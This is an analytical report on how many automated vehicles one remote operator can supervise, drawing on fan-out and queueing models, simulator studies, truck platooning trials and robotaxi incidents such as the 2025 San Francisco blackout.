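Fan-out is the number of robots or vehicles that one person can serve effectively. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working properly again. The formula is

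fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time.

Suppose a car can drive for 10 minutes unattended and then needs 30 seconds of attention. It takes up 30 seconds of the operator's time in every 630, so the fan-out is 630/30, or 21 vehicles.

The result depends heavily on what counts as acceptable performance. If a robotaxi is allowed to stand in a traffic lane for a minute before anyone helps, its neglect time is a minute longer than if it is not allowed to stand there at all. Olsen and Goodrich also point out that designers can lengthen neglect time by making a robot slower, but this doesn't help if the robot has to reach a destination quickly.

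Fan-out is an upper limit, because an operator with 21 such cars would have to be busy every second and the cars would have to request help strictly in turn. If requests arrive at random and answers vary in length, averaging 30 seconds, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of about 95 seconds. With 14 cars, the wait falls to about 36 seconds. Operators also need some idle time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly once people were busy more than 70% of the time.

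The formula also requires the vehicles to be independent. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define this to mean that no robot can do another's job and that no robot's performance depends on another's. Trucks in a platoon are not independent in this sense, while robotaxis usually are, except when one stops in a narrow street and blocks the next.

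### Waiting and failing to notice

Cummings and Mitchell changed the formula to include the time a vehicle spends waiting for the operator:

fan-out = 1 + neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time).

If each car in the example waits an average of 90 seconds, the fan-out drops from 21 to 6. The waiting time includes any time a car queues while the operator helps another one, and any time before the operator notices that the car needs help.

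In one experiment, 12 people, most of whom had military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones on a bombing mission. Each person completed one half-hour session with seven events that required a change of plan and another with 13. The drones spent an average of 264 seconds waiting because the operator had not noticed a problem, but only 35 seconds waiting in a queue. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one.

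Including the waiting time lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The drop was smallest with the most automated version, which armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Another version predicted busy periods and recommended ways to avoid them. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones that needed help at that moment.

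Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. The corrected formula also somewhat overstates the effect of queues, because while one vehicle queues, the operator is working on another, and the formula already counts that work as interaction time. This matters little here because most of the waiting occurred when operators had not noticed a problem. A robotaxi that calls for help avoids much of that delay, provided it detects the problem.

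Operators spend part of the interaction time reorienting themselves. Crandall and colleagues note that a robot's performance can keep falling while the operator works out what it is doing. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure this reorientation time separately because their software recorded when an operator selected a drone but not when the operator understood its situation.

### When many vehicles ask at once

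In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 driverless cars, each car sends a help request once every two hours. Each request takes 30 seconds to answer, and eight operators are on shift.

The fleet seems to have more than enough operators. The cars send about 8.3 requests a minute, and the eight operators can answer 16. If the requests come at random, only about 7% of the cars wait, for about 8 seconds on average. By the fan-out formula, each operator could serve 241 cars, so all eight could serve more than 1,900.

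If a power cut or a network fault makes all 1,000 cars request help within ten minutes, the operators answer 160 of them in that time, leaving 840 waiting. Clearing the queue takes about another 53 minutes, even if no car requests help twice. The average wait is about 26 minutes.

| Operators | Time per answer | Cars waiting after ten minutes | Further time to clear the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30 s | 840 | 53 min |
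| 8 | 60 s | 920 | 115 min |
| 16 | 30 s | 680 | 21 min |
| 50 | 30 s | Almost none | Almost none |

The fan-out formula fails here because it uses averages over a long period, so it gives the same result whether 1,000 requests arrive over two hours or in ten minutes. When many cars hand over control to their own drivers at the same roadworks, each driver handles only one car, but remote operators have to share their time among all the cars requesting help.

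Delays would be much worse if cars needed help repeatedly, as they may when the traffic lights are out at every junction in the area. Suppose each car can drive for ten minutes before its next request. If the operators release 16 cars a minute, only about 160 are moving at any moment, and the queue does not clear until the power returns. In the San Francisco power cut, many Waymo cars needed help at the same time, and their requests backed up.

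### Staffing a remote support centre

In *Beyond safety drivers*, Hampshire, Bao and colleagues (2020) used queueing theory to estimate how many remote operators American cities would need at the busiest time of day. They assumed that 10% of vehicles were driverless, that each needed help once every 11,000 miles, and that helping took ten minutes on average.

Their main model is the Erlang-B formula, which engineers developed for telephone exchanges. It gives the share of requests that arrive when every operator is busy. The load q is the average number of operators who would be busy if there were always enough of them. In the invented fleet, 500 requests an hour at 30 seconds each make q about 4.2. The share of requests that C operators cannot take immediately is then

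B(C) = q × B(C − 1) / (C + q × B(C − 1)),

starting from B(0) = 1. The researchers wanted this share to be at most one in 1,000. To meet that target, the invented fleet would need 12 operators on an ordinary day.

Hampshire and colleagues recognised that requests might come in clusters, for example when a fallen tree stops one car and then the cars behind it. They modelled this by raising the ratio of the variance to the mean of the number of requests in progress to 2 for "bursty" requests and 4 for "highly bursty" ones.

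| Metropolitan area | Miles driven a year, all vehicles | Operators, independent requests | Operators, bursty | Operators, highly bursty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 93.5 billion | 103 | 111 | 122 |
| Los Angeles | 71.8 billion | 83 | 89 | 100 |
| Phoenix | 31.4 billion | 43 | 47 | 54 |

New York has three times Phoenix's mileage but needs only 2.4 times as many operators. A larger pool handles random variation better because some cars are likely to need little help when others need a lot.

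Clustering seems to add few operators in these figures, at most 19 in New York, but the clusters are small. The highly bursty case corresponds to cars requesting help in groups of seven, according to a variance formula in a companion paper. A fault that stops a whole fleet would produce a far larger cluster than these figures cover.

The estimates also depend on how often cars need help. They use a rate of one request per 11,000 miles, taken from California's 2018 reports on test cars, which recorded when the automation disengaged. At an average of 15 mph, that is one request every 730 hours. A driverless car that also needs a person to make routine decisions, such as whether it may pass a parked van, would need help much more often.

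The paper's best-known figure, that one remote driver could replace 14,840 human drivers, is doubtful even on the paper's own assumptions. If the calculation includes only the driverless tenth of New York's traffic, each of the 103 operators covers about 91 million miles a year, as much as about 6,700 average Americans drive.

The companion paper, *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019), deals with requests that arrive in batches, mainly from a proposed method called look-ahead assistance. A car that expects trouble ahead sends its data to the support centre, where software generates many versions of what might happen next. A different operator says what the car should do in each version. The car stores the answers and uses the one that fits what actually happens. A single request can therefore create hundreds of tasks at once.

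Daw and colleagues prove that when batches are large, the backlog behaves like water in a reservoir, jumping with each batch and then draining as the operators work. They calculate how many operators are needed to keep the chance of demand exceeding their capacity to one in 1,000, assuming tasks take a minute on average and batches arrive at random times.

They find that staffing has to grow in direct proportion to batch size but more slowly than the number of batches. If all peak traffic were driverless, Los Angeles would need 2,150 operators for batches of 100 tasks, and Minneapolis 1,170, although people in the Los Angeles area drive more than twice as many miles. These staffing levels ensure only that at least part of a new batch can start immediately. Starting the whole batch immediately would take about 140 more operators in Los Angeles.

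The same mathematics applies if a batch consists of many cars requesting help at the same time. According to the paper, a manager who treats batches as just a higher rate of single requests will always employ too few people. If the invented fleet's usual 500 requests an hour came in five groups of 100, the average load would be the same, but the last car in each group would wait about six minutes instead of a few seconds. Answering every car immediately would take 100 operators, most of whom would have nothing to do between groups.

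### Sharing vehicles among operators

A company also has to decide which operator handles which vehicle. MITRE (2025), a US non-profit research organisation, distinguishes two methods in a report on operations centres. In assignment-based allocation, each operator looks after particular vehicles, while in queue-based allocation, the next free operator takes the next request.

On an ordinary day, cars get help much sooner if the operators share one queue. If each of the eight operators in the hypothetical fleet handled only their own 125 cars, the average wait would be about 33 seconds, because some operators would have several requests while others had none. With a shared queue, the average wait would be less than one second. But when all the cars need help at once, every operator is busy and sharing makes almost no difference.

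The disadvantage of a shared queue is that the operator may never have seen the car before. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* explains that someone who connects to a vehicle remotely has to build an understanding of the scene without the sounds, sense of motion and recent memory that a driver has. However, the operator may have data from the vehicle's sensors and the rest of the fleet that a driver would lack.

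MITRE recommends that companies treat remote assistance as safety-critical until they have enough evidence that it does not introduce risks. An operator who approves a manoeuvre before understanding the scene could create a danger that the car had avoided by stopping.

### Experiments in simulated control rooms

In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, 24 people watched between three and nine simulated vehicles driving around a suburb modelled on Coventry, England. They only had to decide whether a vehicle needed help, because intervening would have been a separate operator's job.

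Participants understood the situation best with five vehicles and performed best with five to seven. With only three, they tended to micromanage and call for intervention unnecessarily. This suggests that giving operators fewer vehicles does not always improve safety, especially if each needless intervention stops a car in traffic.

The evidence about nine vehicles is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, people could manage temporary surges to nine without a significant loss of performance, but Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) says performance "dropped considerably". Both could be true if the drop was noticeable but not statistically significant, which is quite possible with 24 participants.

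Participants took 13 seconds to respond on average. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 180 metres in that time, so a person watching several screens is unlikely to prevent a collision. The delay matters less for a car that has already stopped, but it adds up when many cars are waiting. If operators in the invented fleet needed 13 seconds to understand each scene before giving a 30-second answer, clearing the queue would take about 80 minutes instead of 53.

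If an operator watching several vehicles has to drive one of them, someone else must watch the others. *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on how many extra operators this would require.

In one experiment, 23 people helped automated vehicles through roadworks, with up to four vehicles requesting help at the same time. Participants compared three ways of directing a vehicle: planning its path, guiding its trajectory and setting waypoints. They clearly preferred path planning and rated it the most usable, though they were less satisfied with it. They resolved the fewest requests when guiding the trajectory. The design of the controls alone can therefore change how many vehicles an operator can help.

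A well-designed workplace may also make it easier to do two things at once. Schrank tested a prototype at the German Aerospace Center in simulated situations that called for remote assistance, as described in *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance*. Participants understood the scenes well enough and resolved them quickly, even while doing a secondary task. This is encouraging, but a secondary task is only a partial substitute for a second car with other passengers on another unfamiliar street.

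Alerts can help operators decide where to look. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* reports that a visual alert reduced unnecessary interventions. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), people monitored automated ground and air vehicles. They reported better awareness with touch-based cues, alone or combined with visual ones, than with visual cues alone, and no increase in workload. However, participants rated their own awareness, and people can feel well informed and still miss something.

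Problems occur far more often in these experiments than they would in a working fleet. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, each vehicle met a situation that might call for help about once every ten minutes, so someone watching seven vehicles would face one about every 86 seconds. This rate keeps participants engaged and produces enough data, but researchers can learn little from it about a long quiet shift followed by a sudden burst of requests.

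The limit of five to seven vehicles applies to people who watch every vehicle continuously. Companies that want much higher ratios have to rely on the vehicles to signal when they need help. Such ratios may well work while requests are rare and independent, but none of the control-room experiments tested what happens when dozens of vehicles need help from the same person at once. *What is worse than a back seat driver?* (2026) questions scaling up remote operation and recommends asking under what conditions companies should use it, as well as whether they can.

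### Directing a swarm

Robot swarms seem to show that one person can control far more than seven machines. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this in its OFFSET programme, which aimed to let small infantry units use swarms of 250 or more drones and ground robots.

The operators did not steer each robot. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a system in which an operator chooses a tactic for the whole mission. The software then allocates robots to it and coordinates what they do. In another system, which *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes, control worked as follows:

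1. The operator marked on a touchscreen or tactile tablet where the swarm should concentrate.
2. The software turned the marks into a target distribution, a map of how much of the swarm's effort each area should get.
3. Every robot received this map and worked out its own movements.
4. The operator watched the swarm's progress and planned the next target.

*Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes a swarm in which each robot keeps moving to reduce the difference between where the swarm has spent its time and where the operator wanted it to go. The robots coordinate by radio, and if that fails, the swarm still does at least as well as a single robot would. The operator can therefore leave the swarm alone for a while.

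A group command raises fan-out because the robots share the interaction time. If one 30-second command directs 100 robots, each uses 0.3 seconds of the operator's attention. With a neglect time of ten minutes, the formula gives a fan-out of 2,001. The difference between group and individual commands may explain why experiments disagree about whether there is a limit. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) cites a study by Olsen and Wood in which users had to give goals to individual robots, and adding robots brought diminishing returns beyond about eight. But its own online experiments with large swarms found no such plateau for some tasks.

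Rescuing robots one by one is a different job. If each of the 100 robots got stuck every ten minutes and needed 30 seconds of help, the rescues alone would keep five people busy. A military swarm can often leave stuck robots behind because the others can still search the area. A robotaxi company cannot abandon a car that has a passenger inside or is blocking a fire station.

The OFFSET trials also provide limited evidence about workload. The work on target distributions tested whether the robots followed the operator's instructions. At the time of the 2020 paper, the researchers had yet to test how much mental effort the system demanded of someone also doing another task.

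Group commands could nevertheless help a robotaxi fleet when many cars have the same problem. If traffic lights fail across a district, an operator might authorise every car there to treat dark junctions as all-way stops. In the invented fleet, this one decision could replace most of the 1,000 answers. It would work only if the cars could handle each junction safely by themselves. A car facing a police officer's hand signals or a fallen cable would still need individual help. A wrong instruction would also reach every car at once.

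## Road trials of linked trucks

Road trials can show how often a platoon breaks up in ordinary traffic and why. They show much less about emergencies, because organisers avoid dangerous conditions and few trials run long enough for a rare failure to occur.

### The German trial on the A9

In the second half of 2018, two linked trucks ran between Munich and Nuremberg in the EDDI project, named from the German for "electronic drawbar, digital innovation". The partners were the truck maker MAN, the haulier DB Schenker and Fresenius University of Applied Sciences. According to Deutsche Bahn's *EDDI Elektronische Deichsel* (2019), ten professional drivers took part. The trucks carried dummy loads at first and real freight from mid-September, leaving Munich at 9.30 pm and Nuremberg at 1.30 am.

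The second truck automatically steered, accelerated and braked to follow the first at up to 80 km/h. MAN Truck & Bus' *Faktendatenblatt Pilotbetrieb Platooning* (2019) reports that the second truck's driver always kept both hands on the wheel. The gap was about 15 metres, and sometimes up to 21. At 15 metres, a follower has 0.68 seconds to respond if the lead truck brakes hard, so the system had to do the braking. One driver said the second truck had braked before a human could have lifted a foot off the accelerator.

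The permit barred platooning in many difficult conditions. The trucks had to separate at motorway interchanges, roadworks and accident sites, on gradients above 4%, and in heavy traffic. They could not link on wet roads, and the weather ruled out about a quarter of the runs. About 105 km of the 145 km between the depots was suitable for platooning, and the trucks were linked for an average of 73 km.

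MAN Truck & Bus' *Platooning in the logistics industry* reports that the trucks covered about 35,000 km, the system ran smoothly 98% of the time, and drivers had to intervene only once every 2,000 km. Drivers described no situation as uncontrollable. These figures come from the project partners, one of which built the system.

### What one intervention per 2,000 km means

One intervention every 2,000 km would mean about 17 over the trial's 35,000 km, but that distance includes unlinked driving. If the rate applies only to linked driving, which was about half the total, there were about nine interventions.

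Neither number includes every driver takeover. Deutsche Bahn counts four planned break-ups on each 145 km run, two more because of communication problems and, on average, less than one because a vehicle cut in. The trucks therefore stayed linked for only about 11 km, or eight minutes, at a time. After each break-up, the driver of the second truck had to resume control. Takeovers caused by communication problems alone were more than 25 times as frequent as the reported active interventions.

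The low rate therefore shows that drivers seldom had to overrule the system, not that they seldom had to drive. The partners' summary does not give the reasons for the interventions or the drivers' response times. It does list four situations that a driver rated as critical but controllable, each of which occurred once:

- a broken-down vehicle on the hard shoulder
- a heavy transport overtaking
- an emergency braking manoeuvre
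- an error involving the driver's steering input.

So few events provide little evidence about rare emergencies. If a dangerous failure occurs once in every 100,000 km of linked driving, a trial with about 17,600 linked kilometres has only a 16% chance of encountering it. The absence of any uncontrollable situation rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates higher than about one in 5,900 linked kilometres. A truck that drove 100,000 km a year in a platoon could still have about 17 such situations a year.

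The interventions are also too few to show that drivers can be relied on. Even if drivers handled all 17 successfully, this would support a true success rate of at least 84%, which is short of the 90% needed for a C2 rating. Nine successes would support only 72%. Many of the interventions may have been easy, and all the drivers had trained on the system.

In the trial, platooning affected how drivers behaved after the trucks separated. After 25% of the runs, they kept a shorter distance than usual for an average of 12 minutes, or about 16 km at 80 km/h. During that time, the truck had no link to compensate for the short gap.

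### Where the drivers looked

In *Driver Situation Awareness and Perceived Sleepiness during Truck Platoon Driving*, Castritius, Schubert and colleagues (2021) studied the same ten drivers on the A9. The drivers wore eye-tracking glasses on 20 ordinary runs and 33 platoon runs. The researchers compared steady driving with the 30 seconds after the trucks began to link or separate.

During steady driving, drivers in the second truck looked at the road about 90% of the time, the same as when driving alone. Lead drivers looked at the road about 75% of the time because they also checked the display for the distance to the truck behind. These percentages are imprecise because only six drivers had complete data for this comparison.

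Drivers in both trucks looked at the display far more when the platoon separated.

| Driver of the second truck | Looking at the road | Looking at the display |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks linking | 70% | 27% |
| Trucks separating | 55% | 42% |

Lead drivers followed a similar pattern when the trucks separated, although they did not have to do anything. In the first 20 seconds, drivers in both positions looked at the display about 40% of the time. Castritius and colleagues warn that the platoon is "blindfolded" when both drivers look at the display at the same time.

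A researcher accompanied only one of the two drivers on each run, so the study did not measure how often both drivers looked at their displays at the same time. If their glances were independent, both would be looking at the displays for about 3 of the first 20 seconds, and the trucks would travel 70 metres in those 3 seconds. If their glances always coincided, the overlap would be 8 seconds, or 180 metres. The real overlap is probably more than 3 seconds, because both displays change when the trucks separate.

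The automatic brakes still work during this time, so the danger comes from hazards that the sensors miss. A lead driver's glance away may matter even if the second driver is watching, because the second driver mostly sees a trailer. The researchers suggest projecting the information onto the windscreen and replacing the constantly changing distance in metres with a simple scale. Telling lead drivers that they don't need to monitor the gap might also help.

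The drivers did not report feeling sleepier in the platoon than when driving alone. This seems to conflict with Hjälmdahl's simulator study, in which full automation made truck drivers sleepier. But on the A9, no linked stretch lasted longer than 30 minutes, the platoon broke up often, which kept the drivers busy, and a researcher often sat beside them. Drivers said they had not become tired on these short runs, but one expected eight or nine hours to be "definitely" different.

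### Why platoons break up

Trials elsewhere encountered more varied roads and traffic. They counted different events, so their rates are not directly comparable.

| Trial | Usual gap | What the trial counted | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDDI, Germany | 15–21 m | Six to seven break-ups per 145 km run | Permit rules, communication problems |
| HelmUK, England | 19 m | Break-ups at nine out of ten junctions | Merging traffic |
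| Alberta, Canada | 3–5 s | An average of 60–81 disengagements per trip, depending on the gap | Probably vehicles cutting in |
| Northern Norway | 40–60 m | 0.5–1.1 driver interventions a minute | Junctions, slow traffic, sharp bends |

**Junctions.** National Highways' *HelmUK final report* (2022) describes a platoon of three trucks on the M5 and M6 motorways. A driver joining the motorway may find no usable gap between linked trucks, so the organisers allowed the platoon to stay linked through only about one junction in ten. Junctions were 5.6 km apart on average, or four minutes' driving, and the trucks were linked for only 53.5% of their driving time.

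The safety assessors did not think drivers could manage the gap by judging each junction as they approached it, because they would usually decide to widen it too late. Doubling a 19-metre gap at a speed difference of 2 metres per second takes nearly ten seconds, during which the truck travels more than 200 metres. The third truck has to fall back twice as far as the second. National Highways therefore recommends that future systems widen the gap automatically before unsuitable junctions.

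Longer gaps between linked trucks give drivers more time, but more vehicles cut in. In Germany, more vehicles cut in at 21 metres than at 15, and some drivers wanted an even shorter gap for that reason. In Alberta, two trucks travelled 234 km of motorway at much longer gaps. The Alberta Motor Transport Association's *Cooperative Truck Platooning Systems Trial* (2022) reports an average of 60 disengagements per trip with the gap set to 3 seconds and 81 at 5 seconds. More frequent cut-ins may explain the difference. During linked driving, the following truck braked hardest, at about 2 metres per second squared, when a vehicle suddenly cut in.

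In the ENSEMBLE project, one study of a seven-truck platoon found that vehicles joining the motorway slowly would merge into the middle of the platoon. Connected Automated Driving's *Platooning becomes a reality in Europe* (2022) therefore advises shorter platoons or longer gaps near entries. It also reports that ENSEMBLE's 1.5-second gap saved no fuel, so a gap long enough for a driver to take over may remove a main reason for platooning.

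**Lost or slow links.** Communication problems caused two break-ups on a typical German run. In Alberta, the trucks exchanged data over a mobile-phone link, and the average delay varied by trip from 0.45 to 2.1 seconds. At a 15-metre gap, the longer delays would exceed the time available. While linked, the following truck slowed noticeably 147 times, compared with 71 times for the leader. Disturbances therefore seem to have grown from the first truck to the second, although cut-ins account for some of the extra braking.

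In 2020, a Norwegian trial ran three trucks on 380 km of mostly two-lane rural road. The trucks followed one another using radar and cameras, without vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) communication. *Operational and Infrastructure Readiness for Semi-Automated Truck Platoons on Rural Roads* (Log, Eitrheim and colleagues, 2023) reports that in sharp bends the truck ahead left the sensors' field of view, so the following truck accelerated as if the road were clear. When it detected the other truck again, it braked harshly.

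This surprised the drivers at first, but they learned to hold a foot over the brake or switch the system off before a tight bend. V2V might have prevented the error by signalling to the follower that the other truck was still there. On steep climbs, poorly timed gear changes made trucks fall behind and then speed up to close the gap. The engine maker Cummins also found in tests that traffic and gradients could make the rear truck fall behind and disengage the platoon.

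In the Norwegian trial, Log and colleagues counted between 0.5 and 1.1 interventions a minute by the drivers of the following trucks, while the German rate equals one every 25 hours at 80 km/h. The Norwegian count includes actions such as changing gear and adjusting the set speed, so the true difference is smaller. Still, the rate on a dry German motorway is a poor guide to how often drivers would have to intervene on a mountain road.

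### Platooning since the trials

Frequent break-ups weakened the business case. HelmUK's platoons saved only 0.5% of fuel compared with ordinary adaptive cruise control, although the researchers estimated that an uninterrupted platoon would save 4.1%. Operators with large fleets wanted savings of at least 2%. Transport Engineer's *No near-term case for UK truck convoys* reported that the trial had largely confirmed the industry's negative view. National Highways concluded that the technology, including coordinated braking, would be more useful as a driver aid at normal following distances.

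All the major European truck makers had shown interest in platooning by 2022, but none had announced when it would sell a system. In the United States, the Federal Highway Administration stopped a truck platooning project after a year of failed attempts to solve a technical problem, according to Caltrans' *Truck Platooning Early Deployment Assessment Phase 2*.

Ohio and Indiana nevertheless began a small commercial deployment in April 2025. EASE Logistics hauled freight on Interstate 70 with two trucks linked by technology that Kratos Defense had adapted from military use. In *Driving Change* (Bremer and Failla), the partners report more than 2,700 linked miles (4,300 km) in nearly 50 hours, with the trucks linked for almost half the miles of each trip. At the German rate, drivers would have intervened about twice over that distance. The trucks averaged 8.88 miles per gallon when linked and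 7.86 when not, but part of that difference may come from the roads, since the trucks linked only on the interstate.

The partners planned to run the trucks until May 2026. In March 2026, the two states announced another deployment, with three trucks operated by Nussbaum Transportation. Land Line's *More automated trucks hit I-70* (2026) describes the trucks' equipment as automatic emergency braking, lane keeping and lane departure warnings, with a driver in every truck. These features assist individual drivers and do not require platooning.

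### What a lead driver can control

The EASE trucks use a leader-follower design, which could eventually allow the second cab to be empty. Heavy Duty Trucking explains that the lead driver sets the speed and direction of both trucks, and the second truck follows the leader's path. If a vehicle or object enters the gap between the trucks, the second truck uses its own cameras and sensors to slow down or stop. A professional driver sat in each cab during the deployment, so it did not test how the system would perform without the second driver.

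A lead driver can slow the whole platoon, choose a lane and avoid a road that looks unsuitable. This control depends on the link and on the second truck's steering and brakes. The driver cannot steer the second truck around a hazard that appears after the first truck has passed, or press its brake pedal if its automatic braking fails. A car may also enter the gap between the trucks before the lead driver sees it in a mirror. The second truck therefore has to handle such events by itself.

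The following trucks in ENSEMBLE's autonomous function have no one in the cab to take control, so they need to be able to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre when the link or another essential system fails.

Even if the second truck stops safely after losing its link, the lead driver may have to go back to it. Suppose the second truck loses its link at 80 km/h and brakes to a halt. If the lead driver notices ten seconds later and brakes at the same rate, the first truck will stop more than 220 metres further on. Unless a remote operator can move the second truck, which may be blocking a lane, the driver then has to walk back along the motorway to reach it.

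## Incidents in robotaxi fleets

When a robotaxi stops in traffic, usually nobody aboard can drive it away. Help has to come from the car's own software, remote staff or someone at the scene. In the year to November 2026, a power cut in San Francisco, a mass stoppage in Wuhan and a series of errors on American freeways exposed the limits of all three.

### How remote assistance works

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven developers of automated vehicles how their staff help vehicles from a distance. Most described remote assistance rather than remote driving. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) explains that staff at the driverless truck company can send a truck information or advice but cannot steer, brake or accelerate it. If nobody answers, the truck has to reach safety by itself, for example by pulling off the freeway.

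Waymo's robotaxis work in much the same way. According to Waymo's reply to Markey, a request goes through these steps:

1. The car meets an ambiguous situation and sends a request, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed.
2. Software passes the request to a free agent who holds a certificate for that kind of task.
3. The agent looks at the scene and replies. The task may be as simple as checking whether the car is clean, or as complex as suggesting a path around an obstacle.
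4. The car compares the advice with what its sensors detect, then follows it or rejects it.
5. The agent returns to a shared pool and waits for a request from any other car.

When a Waymo car requests help from an agent, the exchange takes seconds on average, and in most cases the car determines what to do before the agent answers. Agents do not watch the cars between requests, so a car has to detect that it may need help.

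Tesla, which began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, also allows remote driving as a last resort. Tesla said in its reply that an operator can take control only when the car is stationary or moving at no more than 2 mph (3 km/h), and can then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). This lets staff move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo has a more limited tool for moving a stopped car from a fast lane onto the shoulder. An agent can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph (3 km/h) with the steering at a fixed angle, but as of February no agent had used the tool outside training.

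A car takes about 22 seconds to move 20 metres at 2 mph or 100 metres at 10 mph. Either tool could clear a single blocked lane fairly quickly, but to clear dozens the company would need dozens of operators or a long time.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, warns particularly about delays in the data link, which may lead an operator to respond to an outdated scene. It reports average one-way delays from 100 milliseconds at one company to at least 300 at another. Waymo gives a median of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. A car at 50 km/h travels about 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds, but a stationary car that needs advice may wait far longer than that for a free agent.

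All seven companies assured Senator Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. That safeguard has failed at least once. An NTSB investigation cited by Markey's office found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The safeguard protects against advice that conflicts with what the car's sensors show, such as a path through a cyclist. It offers less protection when the car has requested help with the exact question its software could not resolve.

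### How many vehicles each agent serves

Among the larger operators, only Waymo has published staffing figures. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that provides more than 400,000 rides a week. That is one agent for every 43 vehicles, and about 34 rides an hour for each agent. If every ride produced one request, an agent would receive one every 106 seconds on average.

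This ratio is well above the five to seven vehicles in the Coventry experiment, but Waymo's agents do not have to watch every vehicle, so it may be manageable on an ordinary day. That depends on how often the cars need help, which all seven companies refused to tell Markey.

About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and handle simpler requests. Only the Event Response Team, based entirely in the United States, responds to collisions, talks to police and arranges towing. If the 70 agents on duty are split between the two countries in the same proportion as the whole workforce, at most about 35 could do this work for the entire fleet, and probably fewer, because the American half also includes agents outside that team.

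By November 2026, the fleet had grown to 4,488 vehicles. Keeping one agent for every 43 vehicles would require about 105 agents on duty, and about 470 for the planned fleet of 20,000. Waymo expects to need fewer because software improvements have reduced requests per mile. That expectation is reasonable for everyday problems, such as a van parked in the lane. But a larger fleet also has more cars that could get stuck in the same power cut, even if each car needs less help with everyday problems.

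Waymo has four centres, in Arizona, Michigan and two Philippine cities. If one goes down, its work passes automatically to the others. This keeps the service running after a local failure but adds no agents when the whole pool is busy.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, comes closest to describing a plan for a surge. It says in its reply that supervisors monitor how busy the remote staff are and, if necessary, call in more staff, transfer work to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available to passengers. Withdrawing cars is probably the most useful of these measures, since it limits how many can get stuck. But it has to happen before the cars stop, and Zoox does not say at what level of demand it would act.

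Staff also have to stay alert through the quiet hours before a surge. Aurora's remote assistants work 12-hour day or night shifts, while Tesla's typically spend 7.5 hours at their desks. Waymo lets agents log out as soon as they feel tired and sends their work elsewhere. This is sensible for the individual agent, but during a surge each break lengthens the queue.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the electricity company's customers there, according to Fortune. Traffic lights went dark on major roads. Police officers directed traffic, and the city advised people to stay at home.

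Waymo programmes its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and then take turns to cross. But a car would sometimes also send an agent a request to confirm that it was safe to go. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's account of the day, explains that the company had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

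This time the Waymo cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but their requests for confirmation spiked and a backlog built up. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Some stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing, and others stopped in the middle, where drivers had to steer around them. A Mission District resident counted five Waymo cars crowding the junction outside his home, and the driver taking him to the airport had to swerve between them.

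Waymo suspended its service in the area on Saturday evening. It instructed the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves to avoid obstructing emergency vehicles. The company reported that most passengers had completed their trips. Service resumed on Sunday afternoon, although the electricity company was still restoring power to thousands of customers on Monday.

The 7,000 crossings show that the software could often deal with a dark signal, but the success rate is unknown because Waymo did not report how many times a car failed to cross. It also did not report how many requests the cars sent or how long the slowest answers took. The number of Waymo cars on the road that day is unclear.

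### Why the answers fell behind

Waymo said that a cautious check that suited a small fleet produced too many requests when a large fleet met thousands of dark signals. The company therefore began updating its software to give every car information about regional power cuts, so that it can cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for police and firefighters.

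Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He thought the company should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. He asked what would have happened in an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads.

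These explanations are compatible, but they lead to different remedies. The software update reduces how many requests a power cut causes. It would help much less after an earthquake, when cars might face rubble, fallen cables and police diversions that differ from street to street. Suspending the service early would help in almost any emergency, because fewer cars would be on the road when requests began to queue. However, it would also remove transport when people may need it most, after the trains have stopped.

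A rough calculation suggests that simple confirmations cannot easily explain the whole backlog. If each one took an agent 30 seconds, 70 agents could have confirmed all 7,000 crossings once in 50 minutes, a manageable load if spread over several hours. The requests must therefore have been very concentrated, or many of them must have taken much longer than 30 seconds. However, the figure of 70 agents dates from two months later, and they also had to serve other cities.

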